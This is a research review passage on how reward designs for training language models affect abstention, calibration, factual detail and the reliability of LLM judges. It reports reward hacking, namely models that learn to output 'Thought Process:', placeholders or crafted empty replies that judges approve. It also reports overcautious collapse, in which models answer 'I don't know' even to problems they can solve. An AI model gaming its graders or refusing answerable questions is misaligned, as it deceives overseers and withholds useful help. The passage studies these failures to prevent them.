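Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, built a penalty of this kind into training. Their three-way reward gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. They compared it with a two-way reward that gives −1 to both wrong answers and "I don't know".

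The training method was GRPO. Suppose a group of answers to one question contains some wrong answers and one "I don't know". The two-way reward scores them all −1, so it doesn't favor abstaining over answering wrongly. Under the three-way reward, "I don't know" scores above the group's mean and becomes more probable. But if most of the other answers are right, "I don't know" scores below the mean and becomes less probable. The same reward can therefore teach a model to abstain on questions it can't answer and to answer the ones it can.

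Wei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents. They also tried rewards of +0.5 and −0.5 for abstaining. The break-even confidence in the table follows from the rewards.

| Points for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
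| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 removed about 20 percentage points of wrong answers and fewer than 4 points of right ones, so most of that caution was justified. Raising it again to +0.5 removed 3.6 points of wrong answers but 6.1 points of right ones, so most of the extra abstentions replaced useful answers.

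The model trained with the three-way reward also abstained more often when it was less able to answer. It abstained on 84.5% of hard questions that almost no method got right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike its training questions, it abstained on only 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

An older method did much worse on the mathematics. It fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to training questions that the model got wrong in all of 256 attempts. The resulting model abstained on 91.3% of the GSM8K problems and solved 2.4%. Before this training, the model solved 83% with prompting alone, so it had learned to say "I don't know" even to many problems it could solve.

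### When every answer becomes "I don't know"

A harsh enough penalty can have the same effect in reinforcement learning. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty that varied between runs. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of problems, and about 70% of its answers were right. At that accuracy, a penalty of about 2.3 gives answering the same average reward as abstaining.

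| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Number of runs | Abstained after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 2 | At least 99% in both |

At a penalty of 2.9, abstaining scored better on average at first because the model's accuracy was below 75%. But accuracy passed 75% within 40 steps, while the model was still answering most problems, and from then on answering scored better. The race in the paper's title is between this rise in accuracy and the model's shift toward abstaining. At a penalty of 9.4, accuracy reached only 77% to 80% before the model stopped answering. It then had little chance to recover, because when every response in a group is "I don't know", they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from them.

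With the penalty of 2.9, the model abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on 1% of the others, so its abstentions roughly tracked its ability. With the penalty of 9.4, it abstained even on every problem it had solved in all eight attempts. Under Kalai and colleagues' formula, the model should answer a problem it almost always solves, but the formula treats each question separately. Training changes parameters that affect all questions, so a model that learns to abstain on hard problems can start abstaining on easy ones too.

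Other safe answers can replace honest ones in the same way. In another experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov had two models judge whether computer programs contained a bug. Answering "correct" always earned a small fixed reward, while answering "buggy" earned a larger one only if the model also supplied an input that made the program fail. When the fixed reward was slightly more than the average reward for looking for a bug, both models ended up calling almost every buggy program correct. When finding a bug earned three times the break-even amount on average, the models made the opposite error and called about half of the correct programs buggy.

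A model that gives the safe answer every time may still be able to tell true cases from false ones. In a logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to a model's internal activations before reinforcement learning. Training then pushed the model into giving one verdict almost every time, but the same classifier could still rank true and false cases with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. They didn't repeat this check on the models that always said "I don't know".

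They suggest starting with a lenient reward and tightening it once the model has improved. They tested this schedule in three runs on a harder version of the logic task, and the share of honest verdicts in cases where the safe verdict was false never fell below 67%. In three runs that used the strict reward from the start, that share fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many settings had only one run, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to larger systems.

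One earlier result they cite is a complete collapse in Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. Liu and colleagues gave models a list of clues linking the prices of restaurant dishes and asked for the price of one dish. In half the questions, they had removed a clue needed for the solution, so the right answer was "Unknown".

After GRPO training on this task, all three models answered "Unknown" every time, scoring 100% on the unanswerable questions, 0% on the answerable ones and 50% overall. Before training they had solved fewer than 1% of the answerable questions, so "Unknown" was by far the easiest way to earn a reward. But "Unknown" meant that the clues didn't determine the price, not that the model was unsure, and it was false half the time.

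The training would have looked successful to anyone who measured only how well these models recognized unanswerable questions. Liu and colleagues got better results by adding a correct worked solution to every group of answers, so the model always had a good one to learn from. The best of the three models then got 99.3% of both kinds of question right, but the other two still solved only 39% and 23% of the answerable ones.

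### Giving an answer and a confidence

Abstaining throws away the whole answer, even one that is 60% likely to be right. A model could instead give the answer with its confidence and let the user decide whether 60% is good enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model states an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and its reward is

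$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term, known as the Brier score, penalizes both confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones.

If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest, at *p*², when the model's stated confidence *q* equals *p*. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, stating 100% earns 0.2, and stating 0% earns 0. Hedging more than the evidence justifies therefore lowers the average reward, and so does replacing an answer with one less likely to be right, since *p*² rises with *p*.

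Damani and colleagues show that replacing the Brier score in this formula with the logarithmic score, another standard measure of calibration, can reward wrong answers. An honest answer with 60% confidence would earn about −0.07 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of 0%, would earn 0. A model that gave only such wrong answers would be perfectly calibrated, even though its answers would be useless.

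In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. For some questions, Damani and colleagues removed one or both of those paragraphs to give the model good reason to be unsure.

| Training reward | Right answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
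| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

Training on correctness alone made the model right more often, but its stated confidence didn't indicate which answers were right. Adding the calibration reward reduced calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The AUROC of 0.69 shows that the model wasn't just stating its average accuracy every time, although it still often gave a wrong answer higher confidence than a right one.

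The improvement partly carried over to six other sets of questions, where the average calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after training on correctness alone. An error of 0.21 is still large, so a user who sees "80% sure" on an unfamiliar subject shouldn't take the number literally.

### Do evaluators reward hedges?

These experiments used questions with known answers. When people or reward models judge ordinary replies, the effect of a hedge depends on which answers they score highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), citing earlier work, reports that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Yaniv and Foster similarly found that most people preferred a narrow wrong estimate to a wide correct one. Yet Anthropic's crowdworkers often rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Raters may well dislike hedging on a plain factual question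 but welcome it when a direct answer seems risky.

Reward models can learn to prefer hedging from very little data. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) mainly studied reward models trained to prefer harmful advice. As a control, they trained a popular open reward model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical replies, marking the politer reply in each pair as better. The politer replies were also 29% longer and contained 37% more hedging words.

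Puri and Prakash then scored new pairs of replies, covering eight kinds of advice from careers to home repairs, and measured the correlation between the preference for one reply and the difference in hedging. It was 0.07 in the original reward model, close to no preference either way, and 0.26 after training on the 1,000 pairs. The extra hedging may not be the only cause, because the preferred replies also differed in length and tone. Still, the reward model came to favour hedges more on subjects outside medicine, without any explicit instruction to do so.

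The control model also scored harmful advice above sound advice in 9.5% of the new pairs, up from zero. Puri and Prakash suggest hedging may be part of the reason, because the harmful replies in those pairs contained more hedging words on average. They didn't train a chat model against this reward model, so we don't know how much the chat model's replies would have changed.

Counting hedging words is a poor way to detect lost content, as one training pair shows. A user asks about pounding headaches every afternoon at work. The politer reply offers sympathy and recommends water, breaks and a doctor if the headaches continue. The other reply uses many hedges, such as "in many cases" and "generally", but it includes two possible causes, caffeine withdrawal and eye strain. The politer reply has fewer hedges and contains less information, and the training label marks it as better.

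### Medical answers

Defenders of cautious medical replies point out that a chatbot can't examine anyone and often has only a few sentences to go on. A confident wrong diagnosis could delay treatment. Critics answer that many people ask because they need to decide whether to see a doctor, and a reply that only says "see a doctor" doesn't help them decide.

An example from Puri and Prakash's data shows how a reply can be both cautious and informative. A parent writes that a two-year-old with a fever had a seizure that morning and now seems fine. The sound reply says that this was most likely a febrile seizure, which fever can cause in young children, and that a doctor must see the child that day because it was her first seizure, to rule out something more serious, such as meningitis. The harmful reply gives the same diagnosis but says there is "usually no need" to rush to the emergency department.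 Following that reply could be dangerous, even though it contains plenty of hedges.

Advice to see a doctor can be right even when the model assigns a very low probability to serious illness. If missing a serious illness is 500 times as bad as a needless visit, a visit is worthwhile whenever the chance of serious illness is above 0.2%. A model that puts that chance at 1% should still recommend taking the child to a doctor. But it has no reason to leave out the likely explanation, since it can give the parent both.

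The earlier test of hedges also applies to referrals. If a model recommends seeing a doctor much more often for first seizures than for sore muscles after exercise, the recommendation is informative. If it adds the same sentence to every health answer, users will learn to skip it, including the parent who most needs to act on it.

### Political answers

Political questions often mix facts with values, and calibration applies only to the facts. The well-established answer to "Are human activities warming the climate?" is yes, so a model that replies "there are many views on this" is hedging when a plain "yes" would almost certainly be right. "Should the government tax carbon?" is different, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about who should pay and how much. It has no agreed answer to check against, so a model that declines to take a side isn't hiding anything it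 knows.

People usually defend noncommittal replies as even-handed. A chatbot with millions of users could sway an election if it favoured one side, and its users didn't choose it as a political adviser. That is a good reason not to recommend how to vote, but a much weaker reason to be vague about what a carbon tax does to fuel prices, which households pay most, or what supporters and opponents disagree about. A reply that says only "it's a complex issue" leaves out all of this, even though it could include it without taking a side.

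Training on averaged ratings can favour a vague reply even when half the raters prefer a factual one. Suppose a reply states a well-supported fact that half the raters find unwelcome. Those raters give it 3 out of 10 and the rest give it 9, for an average of 6. A bland reply that gets 7 from everyone averages 7, so training favours it.

An evaluator can test whether a model's hedging depends on politics by changing the party involved and keeping the evidence equally strong. If the model plainly states one party's documented failure but says "critics have raised concerns" about an equally documented failure of another, its hedging depends on the party rather than the evidence. If it hedges both, it is even-handed but still expresses doubt that the evidence doesn't support.

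## Why do rewards for factual accuracy make long answers thinner?

A model asked for someone's birthday must either guess or say that it is uncertain if it isn't confident of the date. If the user asks for a whole biography, the model can simply leave the birthday out and include only the facts it is confident in. Rewards for accuracy can encourage this, because the usual way of scoring a long answer counts mistakes but not missing facts.

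### Scoring an answer fact by fact

The usual method goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They found that a single sentence from ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, often some right and some wrong, so marking whole sentences was too crude. Instead, they split each answer into *atomic facts*, short statements with one piece of information each, and checked every fact against a source such as Wikipedia. An answer's *precision* is the share of its facts that the source supports:

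$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

Here *S* is the number of supported facts and *T* is the total number of facts. ChatGPT averaged 58% on biographies of 183 people. Every fact counts equally, and the average leaves out biographies that the model declined to write.

An answer with a single, correct fact has a precision of 100%, while an answer with 50 facts, 45 of them correct, has a precision of 90%. Deleting a fact raises the expected precision whenever that fact is less likely to be right than the others are on average. A model that keeps deleting facts on this basis will end up with only the one most likely to be right.

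Min and colleagues pointed out this weakness themselves and advised reporting the number of facts alongside the score. In their tests, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna both had a precision of about 40%, but Alpaca gave 17 facts per biography and Vicuna gave 46.

Stronger models also lose precision as they write more. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. Precision was 94.5% at about 100 words and 90.5% at about 500. To test whether early mistakes caused later ones, they planted a false detail in the first sentence, but the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before. They concluded that the main cause was "facts exhaustion", in which the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then has to use less reliable details.

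If the number of facts per word stayed the same, about 89.5% of the facts in the extra 400 words were correct, but a reward for precision would still favour cutting all of them.

### Setting a target for the number of facts

In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues proposed a score called F1@K, which also measures completeness. Song, Kim and Iyyer adopted it in *VERISCORE* (2024), a version of the fact-by-fact method that uses web searches and ignores statements nobody could check. The evaluator sets a target of *K* supported facts, and *recall* is the share of that target the answer reaches, up to a maximum of 1. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

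$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

With *K* = 50, the one-fact answer has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.02, so it scores about 0.04. The 50-fact answer scores 0.90. A harmonic mean stays low if either part is low, as does the product of safety and helpfulness in safe-completion training.

The choice of *K* largely decides which answer wins. The table compares four invented answers, with the best score in each column in bold.

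| Answer | *K* = 10 | *K* = 50 | *K* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fact, correct | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10 facts, all correct | **1.00** | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 50 facts, 45 correct | 0.95 | **0.90** | 0.36 |
| 200 facts, 100 correct | 0.67 | 0.67 | **0.50** |

If *K*, the target number of facts, is too low, adding facts beyond it can't raise the score and may lower precision, so the model does best to stop there. If *K* is too high, an answer that is 50% accurate can score higher than one that is 90% accurate.

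Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of facts the tested models gave for each type of question. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) counts only supported facts, which lowers the target. Either way, *K* reflects how much models usually write rather than how much the reader needs. If every model wrote shorter answers, the target would fall. The target is also the same for a famous queen as for a garden designer about whom little is known.

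Amatya, Setty and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), an independent test of five training methods. Depending on which models they used to set the target, *K* for biographies ranged from 5 to 29. As *K* rose, the untrained model's score on the same biographies fell from 0.44 to 0.33. They used *K* = 20 for their main results. Adding one more training run to the pool would have raised *K* to 23, and the only notable improvement over the untrained model would have lost statistical significance.

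Even a rough target for the number of facts is enough to identify extreme cases. FAITH, one of the five methods, trains on very short answers, and the resulting model wrote biographies averaging three words. It had the highest precision in the comparison, 37%, but its F1@K was 0.04, compared with 0.37 for the untrained model.

### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

These scores began as tests, but developers also use them as rewards. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way. They report that when they rewarded only factual accuracy, the model could learn to write much shorter, less detailed answers.

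The preparatory training had a similar effect. The original model wrote ten answers to each question and was then fine-tuned on the most precise one. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported facts per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

They then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

$$R = \frac{S}{T + 1} + \lambda \log(1 + S) + \mu W$$

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no facts. The second rewards detail, but going from one supported fact to two adds far more than going from 40 to 41. In the third term, *W* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. Without this term, a model could earn a high reward by reciting the same accurate encyclopedia article in reply to every question. The weights *λ* and *μ* set how much detail and relevance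 count. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

The table shows the average results on six sets of questions. "Preferred" is how often a GPT-4o judge chose the answer over the original model's.

| Reward | *λ* | *μ* | Precision | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
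| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In this comparison, the precision reward alone didn't make answers thinner. The model gave more supported facts than before, but its answers did worse with the judge. The extra 1 in the reward's denominator may explain why the answers didn't get thinner. With it, a single correct fact earns only 1/2, while 45 correct facts out of 50 earn 45/51, or 0.88. As Amatya and colleagues note, this term rewards longer answers when precision stays the same. The effect fades quickly, though, since ten correct facts with no errors earn 0.91, more than the 50-fact answer.

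The answers became less relevant. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked, "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the detail term to the reward made this worse, while adding the relevance term largely fixed it.

The reward for the main model uses precision and relevance, with the weight on detail set to zero. The next table compares this model with the original on each set of questions.

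| Questions | Precision | Supported facts | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (specific objects and events) | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA (information-seeking questions) | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact (factual requests from users) | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory, hard set | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
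| FactBench, hard set | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |

Precision rose by about 20 points or more on every benchmark, and the model never gave fewer supported facts. Detail increased by 23% on average, but the gain varied widely between benchmarks. About two-fifths of it came from Factory, where the judge slightly preferred the original model's answers.

Amatya and colleagues used about a tenth of the training and couldn't reproduce the joint gain. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on AlpacaFact, but the number of supported facts fell by about a tenth on both. They caution that their run was too short to show whether the full method works.

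They also found that the relevance term was weak. When asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, a model trained without that term said it knew nothing about him, then explained what garden designers do. This earned a factual reward of 0.93. If it had given a single correct fact about Suarez and won the judge's preference, it would have earned only 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The relevance bonus is too small to make up the difference, much like the scope penalty in the patent system that searched for allowable claims.

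### Three ways to stop answers shrinking

Wang, Yang and colleagues used a stricter reward in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025). A long answer earned 1 point if a judge found support for every claim in it, and 0 otherwise. As in the dizziness example, every added claim lowers the chance of passing. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being judged supported, a five-claim answer earns the point 77% of the time and a 20-claim answer only 36%.

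To discourage thin answers, the judge also rated how informative each one was. A bare answer lost 0.2 points, one with some extra information lost 0.1, and a comprehensive one lost nothing. In the example, the five-claim answer would still average 0.57 points after the full deduction, above the 20-claim answer's 0.36.

Answers got shorter. The table gives the average number of correct and wrong claims per answer for Qwen3-4B, one of the two models, calculated from the published claim counts and accuracy rates.

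| Questions | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| About a supplied document | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| Biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

On biographies, where the model had little knowledge to draw on, the training removed most of the errors and raised the number of correct claims. The model also learned to decline about 30% of these requests. On LongFact, where the model had already been right 90% of the time, the training removed about three correct claims for every wrong one.

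Wang and colleagues tried two alternatives to the deduction. One gave the model a point when a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's. The number of claims hardly rose. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge, which was supposed to ignore accuracy, kept choosing the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors. The other compared the number of claims with the number in the original model's answer. This made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three sets of questions. It counted wrong claims as well as right ones, so the model could raise its score by adding guesses. Chen and colleagues' detail term counts only supported facts.

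An all-or-nothing reward doesn't always shrink answers. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer 1 point if a checker found no contradictions between it and documents from the web, and 0 otherwise. They report that their models made far fewer false claims and nearly as many correct ones as before. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they kept the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. They also failed an answer only for contradicting the documents, whereas Wang's team required support for every claim. Either difference could have preserved the detail, but the studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

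### True facts that tell the reader nothing

Precision and F1@K both give full credit to facts that hardly anyone needs. In *Core* (2024), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect precision score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. The scoring program can also create repetition. Song and colleagues found that an earlier method split one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place."

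Core filters the list of facts before anyone checks them. The user or a language model first writes statements that are true of almost every subject, such as that the person exists or breathes. A second model estimates how probable each fact in the answer is, given those statements. The fact's weight is

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid \text{obvious statements})$$

so a fact that anyone could have guessed has a weight near zero, and a surprising one has a high weight. This is Popper's link between content and improbability in a usable form. Core then selects the facts with the greatest total weight, but never two facts where one follows from the other. If an answer states that Michael Collins was a pilot and also that he was the command module pilot of Apollo 11, only the more specific fact remains. The evaluator calculates precision from the selected facts.

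To test the filter, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write biographies full of obvious or repeated facts.

| Biographies | Precision | Precision with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Normal Mistral | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2 trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |

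Without Core, GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, easily beat the normal version of Mistral. With Core, the normal version was well ahead of all the others.

Core still measures only precision, so an answer with one surprising, correct fact scores 100%. It needs something like a recall target to prevent thin answers. Surprise is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. "Stand up slowly" is predictable advice for someone who gets dizzy, but it may be the most helpful part of the answer. And a fact about immigration law can be informative without revealing anything about Leon Wildes, so Core lets users add a separate relevance check.

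Such checks also make mistakes. When Amatya and colleagues used a filter to remove irrelevant claims from the scores, precision for the models that wrote long answers fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on AlpacaFact. But two human reviewers checked a sample of claims, and where they agreed, only 55% of the claims the filter had removed were irrelevant.

### When a shorter answer is better

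Readers often want short, correct answers. Someone who asks when a museum opens doesn't need its history, and a long answer takes time to read and check. Some developers therefore deliberately encourage brevity. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, combines a checklist of facts for each question with a penalty for excessive length.

The experiments give this view some support. The preparatory training reduced the number of supported facts in the answers of Chen and colleagues' model by a quarter, but the model still won 51% of comparisons with the original. The version that gave the most facts won only 45.7%. However, a language model judged these comparisons, and the original model's answers contained nearly as many unsupported facts as supported ones. Readers who prefer a short answer to a long, unreliable one might like a long, reliable answer even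 more.

The break-even rule for answering a single question also applies to each fact in a long answer. If a wrong fact does *h* times as much harm as a correct one does good, an uncertain fact is worth including when its odds of being right are better than *h* to 1. The facts in GPT-4o's extra 400 words have an estimated accuracy of 89.5%, so they are worth including if *h* is below about 8.5. A reader with a general interest in the person would want those words, but a journalist checking an obituary might not.

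By the same calculation, the shorter answers in Wang and colleagues' LongFact results were an improvement only if the harm from a wrong claim was more than about three times the benefit of a correct one. In their biography results, the shorter answers were better for any reader, because the model made far fewer errors and gave more correct facts.

Like precision, this arithmetic gives every fact equal weight. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate about her parents, her half-brother and her exclusion from the line of succession, but never explains how she returned to it and became queen.

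## How can an empty answer satisfy a model that grades it?

A rubric could fix the biography of Mary I by giving points for explaining how she became queen, but only if the judge detects when the explanation is missing. Judges often don't, and some have approved completely empty answers.

The most extreme case is a "null model" that Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues built in 2024, which ignores the prompt and always gives the same reply. In the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, a judge compares a model's replies to 805 requests with those of a reference model. The null model's length-adjusted win rate was 86.5%. It also scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, whose judging prompt lists relevance, depth and level of detail among its criteria.

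A judge receives its instructions, the user's request and the replies as one long text, and has to tell them apart. Zheng's team wrote a reply that looked like part of the grading material, so the judge failed to identify the real request. The same reply worked for every request in the benchmark, so the team didn't need to see the requests. Writing it took deliberate effort, but a model can find simpler empty answers by itself during training.

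### Approval for a colon

In a training run that went wrong, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered some empty answers that a judge model accepts, which they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the model's response, and checked whether the final answers matched. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the trained model's responses were only "Thought Process:", and nearly all the rest were openers such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these responses.

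Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten such strings, on five sets of questions. The strings were a blank space, three punctuation marks, two opening phrases, and the word "Solution" in four languages. None of them answers a question, so every approval is a mistake.

| Judge | Wrongly approved, average | Wrongly approved, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
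| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Even the lowest average could cause problems in training. If a model's real attempts at a hard question succeed 3% of the time, an opener that passes 6% of the time earns twice as much reward on average.

The small Qwen judge made far fewer of these mistakes than the large one. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. As evidence, they report that the errors mostly disappeared when they removed the question from the judge's prompt. The large Qwen judge's error rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school mathematics problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question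 to tell whether two answers agree.

Asking a judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts didn't reliably help. It lowered the large Qwen judge's average error rate to 50.9% but raised the small one's to 40.4%.

The best fix was to train the judge on empty answers. Zhao and colleagues generated solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it as wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and fine-tuned the small Qwen model on both. The model's average error rate fell to 0.1%, although none of the ten test strings appeared in the training data. It also agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did, so it hadn't just learned to reject everything.

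### The judge that supplied the missing answer

*Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a science-training run ruined by the same kind of judge. The instructions told the model to end by putting its answer in a box, with the word "ANSWER" as a placeholder. In an early experiment with 100,000 training examples, the model learned to leave the placeholder in the box, and it was producing only placeholders before it had gone through the data once.

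The judge's written explanations show that it sometimes graded answers the model had not given. One question asked about the function of the nauplius, an early larval stage of crustaceans. The judge received only the placeholder as the model's answer, but in its explanation it quoted a complete sentence about dispersal, feeding and growth, checked that sentence against the reference answer, and approved it. In another case, it presented the reference answer, word for word, as the model's answer.

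The reward that caused this collapse was a single yes-or-no verdict on whether the model's answer matched the reference, not one of the rubrics Chen and colleagues also experimented with. They rewrote the judge's prompt to reject placeholders, but training on its verdicts still made the model worse. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 47.5% to 42.7%, and from 16.3% to 9.8% on an open-ended version. The judge still accepted some wrong answers and rejected some correct ones. For example, it rejected a correct definition of a leiomyoma (a benign tumour of smooth muscle) because the answer left out secondary details such as where these tumours usually grow.

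An existing rubric reward did better on the same training questions, raising the two scores to 48.7% and 18.7%. But the model's responses became very long as it optimized for points on as many criteria as possible.

### Credit for content that isn't there

Someone reading the outputs can easily spot a placeholder, but may miss a fluent paragraph that discusses the right subject without supplying what the rubric requires. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, use the term *vacuous credit* for the error a judge makes when it gives a high score on a criterion even though the response completely lacks the information or action that the criterion requires.

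In one example, a patient with a stent to keep an artery open asks how often to go for checkups and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response mentions that guidelines differ between regions but doesn't ask about location or give any schedule, and the judge marks the criterion as met.

Fan and Yoon measure the vacuous credit in a response as

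$$v = \frac{1}{P} \sum_k w_k \, m_k \, e_k$$

The sum covers the criteria that require the response to provide or do something. For each criterion *k*, *w* is its weight, *m* is 1 if the judge credits it, and *e* is 1 if the required content is entirely missing. *P* is the rubric's maximum score. In the first section's rubric for the dizziness question, a full answer earned 15 points, 4 of them for explaining when to see a doctor. If a judge gave those 4 points to "It's always good to look after your health", the vacuous credit would be 4/15, or about 0.27.

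To see whether such errors matter in training, Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses in one run, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini judged them in the other. Three stronger models then graded responses to separate test questions, and a criterion counted as met only if all three agreed. In both runs, the training reward rose while the independent scores fell.

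Requiring unanimity makes these scores low, but the requirement stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain the decline. Vacuous credit persisted during both runs, but it may not explain the whole decline, since a judge can also credit wrong content.

A deletion test gives more direct evidence. Fan and Yoon used GPT-5.5 to edit 1,000 responses that had received credit in training, making two versions of each. One version omitted everything that could satisfy a particular criterion but kept general remarks. The other omitted general remarks but kept the required content. The original judges then graded both versions.

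| Judge | Awards kept without the required content | Awards kept without the general remarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

If the judges had graded perfectly and the edits were clean, the first column would contain only zeros. Removing the required content eliminated more awards than removing the general remarks, so the grades depended partly on that content. The newer judge's grades depended on it more, but that judge still left about seven in ten awards in place. These figures depend on GPT-5.5 having found and removed all the relevant content, because a leftover hint could justify some of the credit.

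### One wrong award changes the whole group

Vacuous credit given to one response also changes the advantages of the others, because GRPO compares each response with the others in its group. Suppose four responses to the same question score 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The last one earned half its score from a criterion it didn't meet at all, so it should have scored 0.3. The table gives the advantages calculated with the formula in the first section.

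| Response | Score given | Advantage | Correct score | Correct advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.9 |
| C | 0.4 | −1.4 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| D | 0.6 | +1.4 | 0.3 | −1.5 |

The wrong score for D changes how the model learns from all four responses. Training makes D more probable, although it is the worst of them. It doesn't push A and B up, though it should, and it pushes C down much more than it should.

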